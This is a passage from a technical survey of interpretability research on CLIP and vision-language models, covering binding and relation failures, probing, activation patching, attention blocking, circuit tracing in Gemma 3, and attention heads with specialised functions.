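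*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduces a broader benchmark called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. In its word-order task, each picture comes with its real caption and four shuffled versions. *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) lists the kinds of shuffle, including one that swaps only nouns and adjectives. To test negation, *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) uses part of the VALSE benchmark, in which the model chooses between sentences like "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes".

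| Test | Chance | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of one object (edited What'sUp) | 25% | 100% |
| Attributes of objects (ARO) | 50% | 63% |
| Relations between objects (ARO) | 50% | 63% |
| Word order in COCO captions (ARO) | 20% | 48% |
| Prepositions (What'sUp) | 25% | 31% |
| Negation (VALSE) | 50% | 69% |

The ARO and What'sUp scores are for ViT-B/32. The larger ViT-L/14 did no better on What'sUp, scoring 26%, while people scored 100%. Koishigarina and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that CLIP's text encoder handles numbers badly, so CLIP's "counting" head is evidently not enough for good matching.

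Above-chance scores on such tests can come from the captions alone. Li, Du and colleagues checked for this in *Readout Blindness* (2026) by pairing every caption with an unrelated picture. They compared CLIP with NegCLIP, an existing version of CLIP fine-tuned with shuffled captions as wrong answers. On VALSE questions that swap who does what to whom, NegCLIP scored 85% with the right pictures and 63% with unrelated ones, while CLIP scored 73% and 41%. The right pictures raised NegCLIP's score by less than CLIP's, so much of NegCLIP's apparent improvement came from a preference for plausible sentences. On left/right questions with the two directions balanced, CLIP, NegCLIP and SigLIP 2 all scored about 50%.

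Mostajabdaveh and Zhou ran What'sUp again in 2026 on ten encoders, including three sizes of SigLIP 2. They gave each encoder one caption and two photographs of the same objects in opposite arrangements, so a general preference for "left" couldn't raise its score. Average accuracy on left and right was 50.2%.

Training data may contribute to CLIP's trouble with relations, but the rarity of spatial words can't be the whole explanation. Kamath and colleagues found common spatial prepositions in only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B, the dataset behind many OpenCLIP models. In those captions, "left" sometimes meant the viewer's left and sometimes the subject's. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 small CLIP models from scratch on 373,528 pictures, varying the share of captions that stated a true relation up to 100%. The models still averaged 50.0% on left and right. Even when every caption stated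 a relation, the vectors for "left" and "right" captions had a cosine of 0.987. The names of the objects are usually enough to pick out the correct caption in a training batch. Adding each picture's left/right counterpart to the batch removes this shortcut, but the scores stayed between 47% and 53%. These models saw far less data than the public ones, so the experiments don't rule out a benefit at larger scale.

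### Red cubes and blue spheres

Suppose the text encoder simply added up one vector per word, with $r$, $c$, $b$ and $s$ for red, cube, blue and sphere. Then

$$t(\text{red cube and blue sphere})=r+c+b+s=t(\text{blue cube and red sphere})$$

Both captions would have the same vector, so every picture would match them equally well. Li, Du and colleagues prove more generally that any score that depends only on which words a caption contains must be equal for both captions in such a pair, however the model is trained.

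CLIP's text encoder does more than add up word vectors. Li, Du and colleagues found that swapping the words changes the caption's vector and that exact ties don't occur, yet accuracy stays near chance. This can happen if the two encoders record which colour goes with which shape in different coordinates. In the example with four coordinates for red, cube, blue and sphere, the text encoder could use a fifth coordinate for this and the image encoder a sixth. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere would then have the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.5).

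| Caption | Vector | Dot product with picture |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube and blue sphere | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0) | 4 |
| Blue cube and red sphere | (1, 1, 1, 1, −0.5, 0) | 4 |
| Red cube and blue sphere, fifth coordinate moved to sixth | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.5) | 4.25 |
| Blue cube and red sphere, fifth coordinate moved to sixth | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −0.5) | 3.75 |

Both encoders represent the binding, but the score ties because they use different directions. A linear map applied to the captions repairs it.

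Koishigarina and colleagues found much the same pattern in CLIP. On three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects, CLIP chose the right caption over one with the objects' attributes swapped 50 to 56% of the time. They also trained linear probes to predict the attribute of a particular object, such as the colour of the cube, and tested them on combinations not in the training set. The probes were right 95 to 99% of the time when given the picture's vector and at least 99% when given the caption's vector.

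Chance (12 or 25%) is too low a baseline here because a probe can do fairly well without binding. When the researchers trained encoders to recognise which attributes were present but not which object had them, probes still scored 66% for pictures and 85% for text. Probes on CLIP's vectors scored clearly higher in both cases.

The repair keeps both encoders frozen and learns a matrix $A$ that changes the score from $\langle z,t\rangle$ to $\langle z,At\rangle$. This raised accuracy on unseen combinations from between 50 and 58% to between 94 and 97%. The directions used by the image and text probes also became much more alike, with their cosine rising from between 0.09 and 0.20 to between 0.65 and 0.78. This is strong evidence that, for simple scenes, the binding is lost in the comparison rather than in the encoders.

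The evidence from photographs is weaker. A matrix trained on COCO captions raised the ARO score for relations from 63% to 82% and the score for word order from 48% to 81%, but the score for attributes only from 63% to 69%. The training used shuffled captions as wrong answers, as NegCLIP's did, so the matrix may have learned to penalise odd sentences. The modality gap makes this easy because all image vectors share a large component, which a matrix can use to lower an odd caption's score whatever the picture shows. The computer-generated scenes avoid this problem because both captions are equally natural.

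### From the patches to the picture's vector

Before CLIP can bind a colour to an object, its image encoder presumably has to register which patches make up the object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*. They took the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches and trained a probe to predict whether both belong to the same object:

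$$p(\text{same object})=\sigma\big(x^{T}W_1^{T}W_2\,y+b\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. For CLIP's ViT-L, the probe was right 82.9% of the time, versus 72.6% for always answering "different". DINOv2's large model reached 90.2%. In DINOv2, shuffling this signal between patches made it harder to outline objects, which is some evidence that the signal is useful. The researchers didn't run that test on CLIP or measure any effect on matching pictures with text.

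The signal is also fairly local. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that the probability of linking two patches of one object falls with the distance $d$ between them, roughly as

$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

For CLIP, $\lambda$ was about 7.6 patches and the floor $c$ about 0.42. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, the probe was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. CLIP's patches therefore seem to hold a rough grouping, but it is less reliable for large objects and probably also for two similar objects side by side.

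Mostajabdaveh and Zhou looked at what survives in the picture's vector. If $FI$ is the mirror image of picture $I$, then

$$z^-(I)=\tfrac12\big(z(I)-z(FI)\big)$$

is the part of the vector that changes sign when the picture is mirrored. Any linear classifier that tells a picture from its mirror image must use this part. On the What'sUp photographs, probes on $z^-$ read left and right with 77 to 99% accuracy, while CLIP-style scoring of the same photographs against their mirror images stayed at chance in all ten encoders. They searched a million captions for a pair that would do better. On photographs that they had held back from the search, nine encoders stayed near chance. The exception, a convolutional CLIP, reached a median of 68%.

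The image and text directions for left and right were almost at right angles, with cosines no larger than 0.08. If each group of pictures has normally distributed vectors with covariance $\Sigma$, the accuracy of a caption pair should be

$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^{T}\Delta\mu}{2\sqrt{\delta^{T}\Sigma\,\delta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula predicted the observed accuracy on left and right to within 1.6 points on average. With the best possible direction in place of the captions' $\delta$, it gives 93.5%. On these photographs, then, the loss is in the comparison.

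Mostajabdaveh and Zhou got a different result with a stricter test. They pasted two objects onto a plain background and rotated the arrangement in steps of 90 degrees, keeping each object upright. Opposite arrangements therefore fill the same two positions and differ only in which object is where. Probes on the picture's vector could tell horizontal arrangements from vertical ones almost perfectly, but in nine of the ten encoders they couldn't tell which object was on which side. Nonlinear classifiers also failed. The patches still held this information, since a simple calculation on them identified which of the four arrangements was shown with 81 to 99% accuracy.

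The discrepancy may arise because only one object moves between the What'sUp photographs. A probe could succeed by detecting where the small object is in the frame, without representing a relation between two objects. This shortcut doesn't work on the pasted pictures. Ordinary photographs seem closer to the pasted pictures, since the probes on the picture's vector also scored about 50% on a set of cluttered scenes.

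The calculation on patches shows how little the score would need. Let $p_j$ be the vector of patch $j$ in the shared space and $x_j$ its horizontal position. The sum

$$\frac1N\sum_{j}x_j\,\langle p_j,\,t(B)-t(A)\rangle$$

is large if patches resembling $B$ are further right than patches resembling $A$, so it tests whether $A$ is to the left of $B$. On a collection of 118,287 photographs, adding this term raised accuracy on left and right from 51–53% to 81–96%. Li, Du and colleagues recover direction in a similar way, by comparing the average positions of the patches that match each object. Both methods have to be told which two objects to compare and along which axis, so they supply part of the structure that CLIP's own score lacks.

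One neuron-level explanation of binding failures is superposition. If neurons respond to "red" and "cube" separately, their combined activity is the same whichever object is red. Polysemantic neurons make the ambiguity worse. As superposition would predict, Koishigarina and colleagues found that the accuracy of probes on the picture's vector fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. But superposition can't explain why matching fails with only two objects, when the probes still succeed. Finding polysemantic neurons also doesn't establish that they cause the errors. Testing that would require changing the neurons and checking whether CLIP then chooses the right caption.

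### Relations in the text encoder

Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, examine whether the caption's vector keeps the relation at all. They generated captions of up to five sentences from descriptions of real photographs, then changed one colour or one spatial relation, such as "on" to "beneath". A probe trained only on the original captions was tested on whether it could identify the new word. They scored the probe by its accuracy minus chance and compared this with the score of the same probe on word counts.

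| CLIP ViT-B/32, last layer | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| Caption's vector | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Word counts | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Tokens of the changed word | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The text encoder still represents the relation at the word that expresses it, but most of that information doesn't reach the token that becomes the caption's vector. For colour, the vector keeps nearly all the information available from word counts. Caption length accounts for part of the difference. When Garg and Shani kept only the sentence with the changed word, the caption's vector retained 52% of the word-count score for relations and 98% for colour.

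They also trained a probe to tell captions such as "cat on mat" from the reversed "mat on cat", and it was right only 57% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the text encoder loses relations, because reversed captions share no single feature except that they describe something implausible. An encoder could record exactly what is on what, and this probe could still perform poorly.

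These results mean that a better comparison of the two vectors can't repair every failure, because much of the information in a long caption with several relations is lost before the comparison starts. They are consistent with the near-perfect text probes of Koishigarina and colleagues, whose captions were short and paired each colour with its object.

### How negation travels through the text encoder

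Negation is the one case where researchers have traced the effect of a single word through CLIP's text encoder. Quantmeyer and colleagues did this with activation patching. They ran the encoder on "There are some giraffes", replaced the activation at one layer and token position with the one from "There are no giraffes", and measured the change in the matching score, $d^*$. They then divided $d^*$ by $d$, the difference between the two sentences' original scores. A value of 1 means that patching that one activation reproduces the full difference.

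In the first layers, almost all of the effect was at the word "no". When the negated sentence was the wrong answer, the effect there fell from 0.69 after layer 3 to 0.18 after layer 4. By then the final full stop accounted for 0.36 and the end token, which supplies the caption's vector, for 0.19. The end token's share grew with each later layer. Only about 8% of attention heads attended specifically to "no", and most of these were in the early layers. The most selective one was in layer 4, where the information moves, and it attended to "no" mainly from the full stop.

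These heads are specialised in the sense that they respond to negation. Quantmeyer and colleagues didn't test whether removing them would affect only negation. They traced only the 153 sentences, out of about 500, that CLIP had classified correctly by a clear margin.

The heads attended to "no" just as strongly when CLIP chose the wrong sentence, and the strength of their attention didn't predict the score, so the failures must have another source. CLIP may sometimes get "There are no giraffes" wrong because the giraffes in the picture are small. When Quantmeyer and colleagues kept only pictures in which the animal or object filled at least a tenth of the frame, accuracy rose from 69% to 85%.

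## How picture information travels through a vision-language model

Suppose someone gives LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a cat on a bed and asks "What is on the bed?" The language backbone receives 576 visual tokens, followed by the words of the question, and must produce "cat" at the last position. Its causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so information can pass from the picture to the question but not back. Picture information can reach the last token directly from the visual tokens or through the words of the question. Researchers have disagreed about which route VLMs use.

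### What the visual tokens hold

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) began by asking which visual tokens carry information about an object when they enter the backbone. They replaced some of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens with an average token and checked whether the model still mentioned the object when describing the picture. When they replaced the tokens for the object's patches and the patches next to them, about 33 tokens, the object disappeared from 72% of the descriptions. Replacing the 40 tokens that a gradient-based method ranked as most important removed it from 49%, while replacing 40 random tokens removed it from only 2%.

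In these pictures, then, most information about an object enters the backbone close to where the object is. But the objects were small, and the researchers kept only pictures in which the model failed to name the object when noise covered it. This excludes objects the model could have guessed from the rest of the scene, which may be why Kumar S and colleagues found many influential tokens outside the relevant region.

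The tokens don't correspond to words at this stage. To follow them through the layers, Neo and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model normally multiplies the last token's final state by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an intermediate state:

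$$p_i^l=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,h_i^l)$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, and $p_i^l$ gives a probability for each word. Surprisingly, this works on visual tokens even though LLaVA is never trained to predict a word at those positions.

Neo and colleagues applied the lens to 170 photographs with large objects. In the best layer for each photograph, usually about three quarters of the way up, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches decoded to its name. Some patches decoded to something more specific, such as "diam" (for "diamond") on a patterned sweater. In Qwen2-VL 2B, only 6.5% of the object's patches decoded to its name. Choosing the best layer for each photograph raises both figures somewhat, while counting only the object's exact name lowers them.

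The logit lens understates how much information the early layers contain. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the image patches showing a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from LLaVA's middle layers onwards. But *LatentLens* (2026) reports that the result depends on the decoding method. With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of visual tokens were interpretable in the lower layers of every model tested. When the tokens were instead compared with the model's input word embeddings, 34 to 62% were interpretable from the start in models built on OLMo, but fewer than 20% in models built on Qwen2.

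Decoded words can be misleading in the late layers too. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes patches that decode to commas and articles in layers 26 to 28. After the researchers removed a component they attribute to a general bias towards text, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

As with a probe, a readable word doesn't show that the model uses the information. Neo and colleagues found number words at background patches in a picture of several apples, but replacing the tokens at those patches didn't change the model's description.

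### The first causal tracing

The first attempt to trace a picture's causal effect through a VLM used BLIP, an older design in which the question's tokens take in the picture through cross-attention, a separate attention stage for image patches. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, added enough noise to the image embeddings to make BLIP answer questions about colour wrongly. They then restored the original state of one token $T$ at one layer $L$ and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back:

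$$\Gamma_{L,T}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery. Across 200 questions, nearly all the effect was in the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the answer decoder. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process vision and language separately until the end, or that the final layers might override the earlier ones.

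The noise is a third possible explanation. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a second real photograph that differed in one respect, such as a goat lying on grass instead of a puppy. This kept the activations within their normal range. With these pairs, the middle-layer MLPs had large effects in both BLIP and LLaVA, while noise again identified only the last layer as important. The noise therefore probably caused much of the late effect that Palit and colleagues found. Golovanevsky and colleagues also found that some of BLIP's cross-attention heads pick out the relevant object, while the most influential heads in LLaVA don't, so results from BLIP may not apply to LLaVA's design.

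### Blocking attention between tokens

While patching changes a token's representation, attention blocking (also called attention knockout) stops one group of tokens from attending to another. The experimenter adds $-\infty$ to the raw attention scores for the chosen pairs of tokens before a head's softmax. Those pairs then get zero attention weight, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to 1.

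Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this in LLaVA-1.5 13B, which has 40 layers. They used six kinds of question about photographs, kept those that the models answered correctly, and blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time. The order of events was much the same for all six:

1. In layers 0 to 4, the question's tokens take in information from the whole picture. Blocking this lowered the probability of the right answer by about 60% on average.
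2. Around layer 10, they take in information from the objects that the question mentions. Blocking this lowered the probability by about 21% for four kinds of question and by less for the other two.
3. In the middle layers, the last token takes in information from the question. Blocking this lowered the probability by up to about 30%. Blocking the direct route from the picture to the last token made little difference.

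Steps 1 and 2 depend mainly on different patches. Most of the early drop came from blocking patches outside the relevant objects, while most of the later drop came from blocking the objects' own patches. But there are usually far more outside patches, which could explain part of the early drop.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the last token. The probability of the right answer in lower case rose from almost zero to between 20 and 70% around the middle of the network, then fell in the higher layers as the capitalised form replaced it. In the example, "cat" would appear about halfway up and become "Cat" nearer the end. The depth varies, though. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with a small Qwen model, patching the last token had its main effect about three quarters of the way up.

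In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) gave a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, the prompt "describe the image" and blocked the generated words from attending to the picture. A language model then compared the objects in these descriptions with those in the normal ones. The F1 score was 0.4, where 1 means the two lists match and 0 means they have nothing in common. The descriptions still named the main objects, such as a cat in a sink, but lost details such as the toothpaste. The tokens of "describe the image" must therefore have held a rough summary of the picture.

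When Kaduri and colleagues blocked attention from the prompt to the picture instead, the score fell to zero. But the model mostly apologised and said it couldn't describe images, so it may have behaved as if there were no picture. In that case, less of the picture's content normally passes through the prompt than the zero suggests.

Access to the picture in only layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the total, was almost enough. It gave a score between 0.75 and 0.81, and even harmless blocking gives only about 0.8 because the comparison is noisy. This seems to conflict with the large early drop that Zhang and colleagues measured. However, the two teams used models of very different sizes, and the probability of a single word may be more sensitive to blocking than a list of objects. Zhang and colleagues also found that the outside patches contributed less in the early layers of the 7-billion-parameter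 LLaVA, so the importance of these layers varies even within one model family.

Neo and colleagues found evidence for the direct route in LLaVA-1.5. When they blocked attention from the last token to the object's patches and their neighbours in all layers, performance on a hundred questions like "What is on the bed?" fell to 67% of its normal level. Among the narrower ranges of layers they tested, blocking the middle-to-late layers had the largest effect, reducing performance to 82%.

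### Two routes to the answer

Blocking a route shows whether a model can work without it, but doesn't show whether the model normally uses it. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, therefore combined blocking with patching. They asked Qwen3-VL 4B the same question about two pictures with different correct answers. In every layer, they copied the states of the question's tokens from the second run into the first. The visual tokens then supported the first picture's answer and the question's tokens supported the second's, so the model's answer showed which tokens it relied on.

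The table gives the results for three tasks: naming an object, saying where one object is relative to another, and saying where an object is in the picture. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from blocking attention instead.

| Qwen3-VL 4B | Answers that followed the question's tokens | Picture to last token blocked | Picture to question blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
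| Naming, simple shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naming, photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations, simple shapes | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relations, photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Location, simple shapes | 0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Location, photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

For naming objects, the model almost always relied on the visual tokens, yet blocking the direct route did no harm. Salazar and colleagues explain this with a fallback. They replaced the picture with noise and gave the question's tokens the states they had had with the real picture. The model still named the object correctly in 82% of photographs and for all the simple shapes. The question's tokens therefore contain the object's identity even when the model normally takes it from the visual tokens. For relations, the question's tokens are the normal route. (How they represent positions is a separate matter, which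 comes later.)

The prompt can also change the route. When the prompt listed the possible answers, naming an object relied much more on the question's tokens. With the photograph of the cat, Qwen would probably use the direct route for "What is on the bed?", but rely more on the question's tokens if the prompt added "Answer only with cat, dog or horse". Rewording the question without changing the task did not have this effect.

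This explains much of the disagreement among earlier studies, because they used different tasks and prompts, and blocking may have activated the fallback. The preferred routes were the same in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, and similar in InternVL3.5 4B and LLaVA-1.5 7B. But blocking affects some models more than others. When LLaVA's question tokens couldn't attend to the picture, its accuracy at naming simple shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as Qwen's without a picture. The direct route alone was evidently not enough, even though patching had identified it as the normal one.

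The last part of the text route is also uncertain. Blocking attention from the last token to the question's words lowered Qwen's accuracy on relations in photographs by only 1.5 points. Salazar and colleagues suggest the information may have passed through the formatting tokens around the question, which they left unblocked.

### Building an attribution graph

Blocking and patching whole groups of tokens can show where information moves, but not which concepts it consists of. Circuit tracing addresses this by following individual features. A team mostly at the University of Illinois applied it to Gemma 3 4B in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*. The backbone of this model has 34 layers and receives 256 visual tokens per picture. Unlike LLaVA, it lets these tokens attend to one another in both directions. The method has six steps:

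1. Train a transcoder for every MLP in the backbone, on a mixture of text, captioned pictures, and questions about pictures. Each transcoder keeps the 48 most active features at each token.
2. Run the model on one picture and prompt. Record the active features, the attention weights and the normalisation factors.
3. Compute what each transcoder misses, $e(x)=\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)$, and add it to the graph as an error node.
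4. Hold the attention weights and the other nonlinear parts at their recorded values. The model is now linear around this input, so the contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\;f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\,T}\,J_{s\to t}\,f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

5. Remove the weakest nodes and connections.
6. Label the remaining features from the pictures and text that activate them most, and group features with similar roles by hand.

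In step 4, $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$ is the direction $s$ writes, $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ is the direction that activates $t$, and $J_{s\to t}$ describes how the layers in between transform the signal. A feature's input is the sum of the contributions to it. For example, if a feature for Mars receives 1.2 from a feature for planets, 0.5 from one for reddish surfaces and −0.2 from an error node, its input is 1.5, and the planet feature contributes the most.

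An error node shows how much the transcoders missed, but not what they missed. Small errors can also accumulate across layers, as Chatzoudis and colleagues found when they replaced the MLPs in CLIP. The frozen attention weights are a more serious limitation for tracing how information from a picture affects the answer. The graph can show what the last token received from the cat's patches, but not why it attended to them, because it treats the attention pattern as fixed.

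### The circuits in Gemma

For a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet", the graph leads from general visual features for planets to more specific ones, and then to a feature that responds both to images of Mars and to its name. The planet features also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contains neither. Features that combine a visual and a verbal concept mostly appeared from about layer 20 onward.

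A picture of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar, and another for animals with "sea" in their names, including sea urchins and sea slugs. A third feature in the same graph represented the Pacific coast from California to Japan, where sea otters live.

In a third example, the model answered that a hand with six fingers had five. In the graph, a visual feature for hands led to features for the number five, which led to the answer. The team found no feature for six. The model seems to have recalled the usual number of fingers on a hand instead of counting those in the image. The image encoder may not have represented the sixth finger clearly, or the backbone may have ignored it.

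The team also traced how the model processed an addition problem in a picture. Features for small numerals appeared in the lower layers, and features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper ones. Some features responded to groups of three objects or to the number 3 on the axis of a chart. The team suggests that part of the addition may take place in visual features, but acknowledges that it is hard to tell features that compute a sum from those that only represent the result.

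To test the Mars circuit, the team suppressed its visual Mars features in the middle layers and activated the Earth features from a matching graph. The later features and the answer then changed to ones related to Earth. This is good evidence that these features can control the answer. But the team judged such results by inspection and made the changes in the replacement model, which has transcoders in place of the MLPs. The team doesn't report a success rate over many pictures or a comparison with random features.

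Few circuits have been studied, partly because each one takes so much computing and human time. Computing one graph takes about 20 minutes on an H100, a high-end graphics processor, but collecting the examples needed to label its roughly 1,000 features takes about 20 hours of processor time. People then have to interpret the features. The circuits are therefore detailed case studies, and nobody yet knows how typical they are.

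### Grounded and hallucinated words

A word in a caption is visually grounded if it depends on the picture, and hallucinated if the model produces it without support from the picture. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between the two kinds of word in Gemma 3 4B. For each image patch, they added up the transcoder features' contributions to a chosen word. They then removed the ten patches with the highest totals and measured the change in the word's probability. In their examples, this lowered the probability more than removing patches chosen with sparse autoencoders.

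As a control, they paired unrelated pictures with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" and found that removing the top patches had almost no effect. This is a weak test of the method, because removing any patches should have little effect when the answer doesn't depend on the picture. A more informative result is that the graphs for these questions had very few connections between the picture and the answer.

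To study hallucinations, Damianos and colleagues used 50 correct and 100 hallucinated responses, labeled by GPT-5. They reduced each graph to five numbers, including the average distance between connected tokens and how evenly activity was spread over the features. A simple classifier using these numbers reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it ranked a random hallucinated response above a random correct one 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, although the random baseline in the experiment scored 55%.

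The differences behind this result are small. The average token distance was 64.5 in hallucinated responses and 69.6 in correct ones, and activity was slightly more concentrated in a few features. Distance may also depend partly on response length. More importantly, the labels apply to whole responses, so the classifier can't identify which word in a caption is hallucinated.

The features are also hard to interpret individually. Of the 40,960 features in a layer, about four were active for only one word, while just over half were active for between 21 and 100 words. Expecting a feature to respond to only one word is strict, since a feature for dogs should respond to both "dog" and "puppy". But 45 features were active for all 2,413 words tested, so whether they are active can't help separate grounded words from hallucinated ones.

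## Heads and experts with separate jobs in vision-language models

Training may have divided perception, memory and reasoning between different parts of a VLM's language backbone. Researchers have looked for this division in attention heads, as they did in CLIP's image encoder, and in "experts", which are small MLPs that each process only some of the tokens.

### One probe for every head and function

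Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, asked whether particular heads support particular steps of reasoning. They started with 2,000 questions from existing benchmarks. GPT-4.1 split each into simpler subquestions and labelled each subquestion with one of eight functions. After human annotators checked the results, the dataset, CogVision, contained 1,409 questions and 5,744 subquestions.

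Three of the functions mainly concern vision: low-level reception (such as colour and shape), high-level reception (objects and scenes) and recall of visual knowledge. The other five are understanding text, recall of verbal knowledge, mathematics, inference and decision-making. One question shows a table from a medical study and asks for the odds ratio. Its subquestions ask for the numbers in the table (high-level reception), the formula (verbal knowledge), the result (mathematics) and the matching option (decision-making).

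The researchers tested six models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters from the InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma families. They used only subquestions that the model had answered correctly, and averaged each head's output over the most informative words of the answer. They then trained a separate probe for each head and function:

$$p=\sigma\big(\langle\theta,\,[\bar x_{l,h};\,\bar x_l]\rangle\big)$$

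Here $\bar x_{l,h}$ is the averaged output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $\bar x_l$ is the mean over all heads in that layer, and the semicolon concatenates the two vectors. The probe's task is to distinguish subquestions with the target function from an equal number with other functions.

In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, fewer than 7% of heads had a probe accuracy above 0.9, counting all eight functions together. About 18% of the functional heads served more than one function. For the causal test, Jiang and colleagues took the 10% of heads with the highest probe accuracy for a function and multiplied their output by 0.001. The table gives some of the scores, which measure how well the answers match in wording or meaning.

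| Model and function | Random heads masked | Selected heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 2B, low-level reception | 82.44% | 62.68% |
| InternVL3 8B, high-level reception | 91.25% | 65.97% |
| Gemma 3n E2B, high-level reception | 67.64% | 63.48% |
| Gemma 3n E2B, visual knowledge | 62.57% | 8.57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, mathematics | 89.76% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, low-level reception | 88.80% | 38.00% |

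Masking the selected heads usually did far more damage than masking random ones, although the difference was not statistically significant in about a quarter of the 48 combinations of model and function.

### Are these heads specific to their functions?

The probes may make heads look more specialised than they are, because every probe in a layer also receives the layer's average. If that average alone predicts a function with 88% accuracy, every head in the layer can score about 88%, whatever the head does. The selected heads may then cluster in a few layers. Masking many heads in one layer could do more damage than masking the same number chosen at random, which would be scattered across the model.

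One of Jiang and colleagues' checks suggests that the layer average matters a great deal. In Qwen2.5-VL 3B, masking the mathematics heads chosen with the average lowered the score to 2%, compared with 88% for random heads. When they chose the heads without the average, masking them gave a score of 85%, compared with 93% for random heads. They take this as a reason to include the average, but it also means that the heads whose own output best predicted mathematics were hardly needed for it.

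A probe could also predict the function label by detecting the type of answer, because the probes use activity from the words of the answer. In the published examples, mathematics questions have numerical answers and decision questions often have an option letter. Annotators corrected GPT-4.1's labels where necessary, and the subquestions for different functions overlap in length and phrasing, but neither prevents this.

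Scores near zero are also ambiguous, since a model that can no longer produce a usable answer fails at everything. In one published example, a model with its text-understanding heads masked replied "Your answer here", the placeholder from the prompt. Other examples look more like the loss of one function. In one, a model with its high-level reception heads masked recommended a sandwich for someone with a cold and overlooked the bowl of soup next to it.

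Jiang and colleagues masked the heads for one function and tested another. For example, they masked verbal-knowledge heads and asked about visual knowledge. Masking a function's own heads impaired it more than masking another function's heads. General damage can't easily explain this difference, so it is good evidence that the heads are at least partly specific to their functions. The result doesn't show that the other function was unimpaired, which separability would require.

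A further experiment suggests that masking the heads for one function often impairs others too. The researchers masked the heads for one of five perception, memory or language functions in Qwen2.5-VL 3B and had the model work through the subquestions in order. On mathematics steps that the unmasked model had answered correctly, accuracy fell to between 17% and 50%, depending on which heads were masked. The researchers interpret this as evidence of a hierarchy in which reasoning depends on perception and memory. However, general damage to the model would produce the same pattern, and this experiment did not include a control that masked random heads.

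They also replaced the selected heads' activity with activity from subquestions about another function, which avoids unnaturally small outputs. Scores in Qwen2.5-VL 3B still fell to 0% for low-level reception and 17% for mathematics. But without the same test on random heads, it is hard to know how much of the drop comes from inserting activity from a different question.

The effects often didn't carry over to ordinary benchmarks. On OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge about photographs, masking the high-level reception heads lowered the score of Qwen2.5-VL 3B from 54% to 7%. The other five models' scores changed by three points or less. On Clevr-Math, a set of arithmetic problems about simple shapes, masking mathematics heads lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-VL 3B and InternVL3 8B from over 90% to 0% and 13%, respectively. Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost 11 points, and the remaining three models lost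 at most one.

### Heads for spatial subquestions

In *Attention in Space*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to spatial reasoning. Their dataset, CogVSR, has 1,142 questions and 3,759 subquestions, each labelled with one or more of eight functions. These include spatial perception (where a dog is relative to a horse) and relational reasoning (whether the dog's direction points towards the horse). The models they studied include two larger ones, the 11- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 Vision.

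Instead of one probe per head, they trained a single classifier on the outputs of all heads together. The importance of head feature $j$ for function $c$ is

$$I_j^{(c)}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \hat y_c}{\partial \bar x_j}\,\bar x_j\right]$$

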